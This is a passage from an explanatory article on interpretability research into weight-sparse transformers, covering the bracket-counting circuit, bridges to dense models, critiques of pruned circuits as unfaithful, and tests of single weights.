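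Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. If the model relies on this circuit, it should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also cause errors. Both predictions held for the full model, with nothing ablated. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. But any method that averages over the text would have this weakness, whether or not its features lie on single neurons.

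### The price of sparse weights

Across models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, Gao and colleagues consistently found that setting more weights to zero, with the total number fixed, made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Widening spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so this result fits the idea that features share neurons because models have too few of them. But a wider model also gives training more choice over where to put the connections, which could improve prediction by itself.

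Keeping the circuits of sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Part of the extra computation is due to hardware, because current chips multiply dense blocks of numbers efficiently and cannot easily skip scattered zeros. The amount of extra computation is therefore a poor measure of how much ordinary models rely on spread-out features.

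Even under strong pressure, concepts in circuits for harder tasks often still involved several nodes that also served other functions, though there was much less sharing than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may be too narrow, or that a little superposition among small groups of nodes is useful to a model. If the second explanation is right, partial alignment would be the normal outcome even when training strongly favours full alignment.

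### Bridges to a dense model

Nobody is likely to train a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and feed-forward block. During training, they penalised errors in translation. They also ran one model up to some point, translated its activations, ran the rest of the other model on them, and penalised any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's.

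They tested the bridges by changing one coordinate in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In the first test, the text contained a double-quoted string, and they moved the sparse model's quote-type coordinate towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a coordinate that indicates whether the current line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

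These are only two tests, on four-layer models with hand-picked coordinates, but they show that a bridge can find directions that influence a dense model. They do not show that the dense model represents each of those features with a single neuron. A bridge maps one coordinate of the sparse model to a direction that can mix all the coordinates of the dense model's residual stream, and Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder. The result therefore fits the view that features are spread across neurons at least as well as the view that they align with single neurons.

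### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. The models had three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence opening with one name, completing openings like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The researcher counted nodes instead of edges and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The reduction therefore depends on the task, but it is not just a result of counting edges.

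The same researcher then gave four reasons to doubt that the circuits reflect what the full models do. The most striking comes from a nonsense task, in which the correct word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes, so the nonsense task was harder. But since pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the full model does not have, it can also find the wrong circuit for a behaviour the model does have.

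A pruned circuit can also leave out an important step. In the original model, one attention head attended mainly to the name when the model predicted the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no nodes for computing where to attend, so the head averaged over all the tokens equally. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the original model. The difference may be only a shift in the zero point, with male names scoring higher than female ones in both cases. Stronger evidence comes from a node that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit. It did not do so at the end of the sentence in the original model, so it could not have helped to choose the punctuation there.

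The last test used new prompts in which both names had the same gender. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed on them either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method works on the new prompts. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on them, so it must mostly have used the first method. But of the 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that failed almost completely on the new prompts.

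Normalisation may again be part of the explanation. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies what is left, and a few nodes that had little influence can then decide the answer. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger. They also generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this is not a complete solution.

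As the researcher says, the criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. It also does not fully apply to the OpenAI circuits, because the researcher's tests set ablated nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

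Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the nodes outside a circuit can be given any values they take on other text. They argued that fixing those nodes at their averages is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better. But the nonsense task shows that ablation can make a circuit look much better than it should, at least when it sets nodes to zero. Their strongest evidence is the bracket circuit, because an artifact of the pruning would probably not have predicted new mistakes in the full model.

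Another researcher, commenting on the criticism, wrote that such circuits arise because the effects of the ablated nodes happen to cancel. The commenter suspected that recent work on neurons in ordinary models has the same problem, but had not checked. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works for the worst choice.

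### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid these problems by not using pruned circuits. They set a single feed-forward weight to zero and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule held, and then only where it did not. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight where it held recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule held at no more than half of all positions. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model mattered only at the words "import" and "from".

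| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from OpenAI | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from the February replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the February replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules could mention only nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that such rules could not describe.

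Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to understand, and this evidence does not depend on the disputed pruning. But the low scores for dense models are weak evidence about their neurons, because a neuron devoted to one feature might read it through thousands of small weights, none of which matters much alone. In the sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds mostly to numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights had separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Whether such a neuron represents one feature or several depends on how finely one divides features, as it does when a larger dictionary splits an entry.

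### From specially trained models to ordinary ones

The clearer neurons and smaller circuits are evidence that ordinary models are not already fully aligned with their neurons, since a fully aligned model should not have changed this much. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the method. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits in an ordinary model, but they left the attention blocks running, whereas the OpenAI circuits had to include every attention channel they used.

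It is harder to judge how much performance a model loses when training aligns its features with single neurons, because sparse weights restrict how many features a neuron can combine as well as how features are stored. A neuron that detects the name of any country might need to read 100 features, one for each country. With a limit of ten connections, it could not do this even if every feature had its own coordinate. A sparse model can therefore perform worse than a dense one even if none of the dense model's features were spread across neurons.

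SoLU without the extra normalisation pushed features more directly to align with single neurons. It also made the models perform worse, but poor training could have caused that. One way to check is to see which abilities suffer. If models spread out rare features because they have too few neurons, forcing alignment should hurt their knowledge of obscure facts more than their grammar, while a general training problem should hurt both. Elhage and colleagues found that, even with the normalisation, SoLU models seemed slightly worse than ordinary ones at trivia questions and better at arithmetic. This would be expected if rare facts depend on shared neurons, but it comes from only two of several tests, and the others showed no consistent difference.
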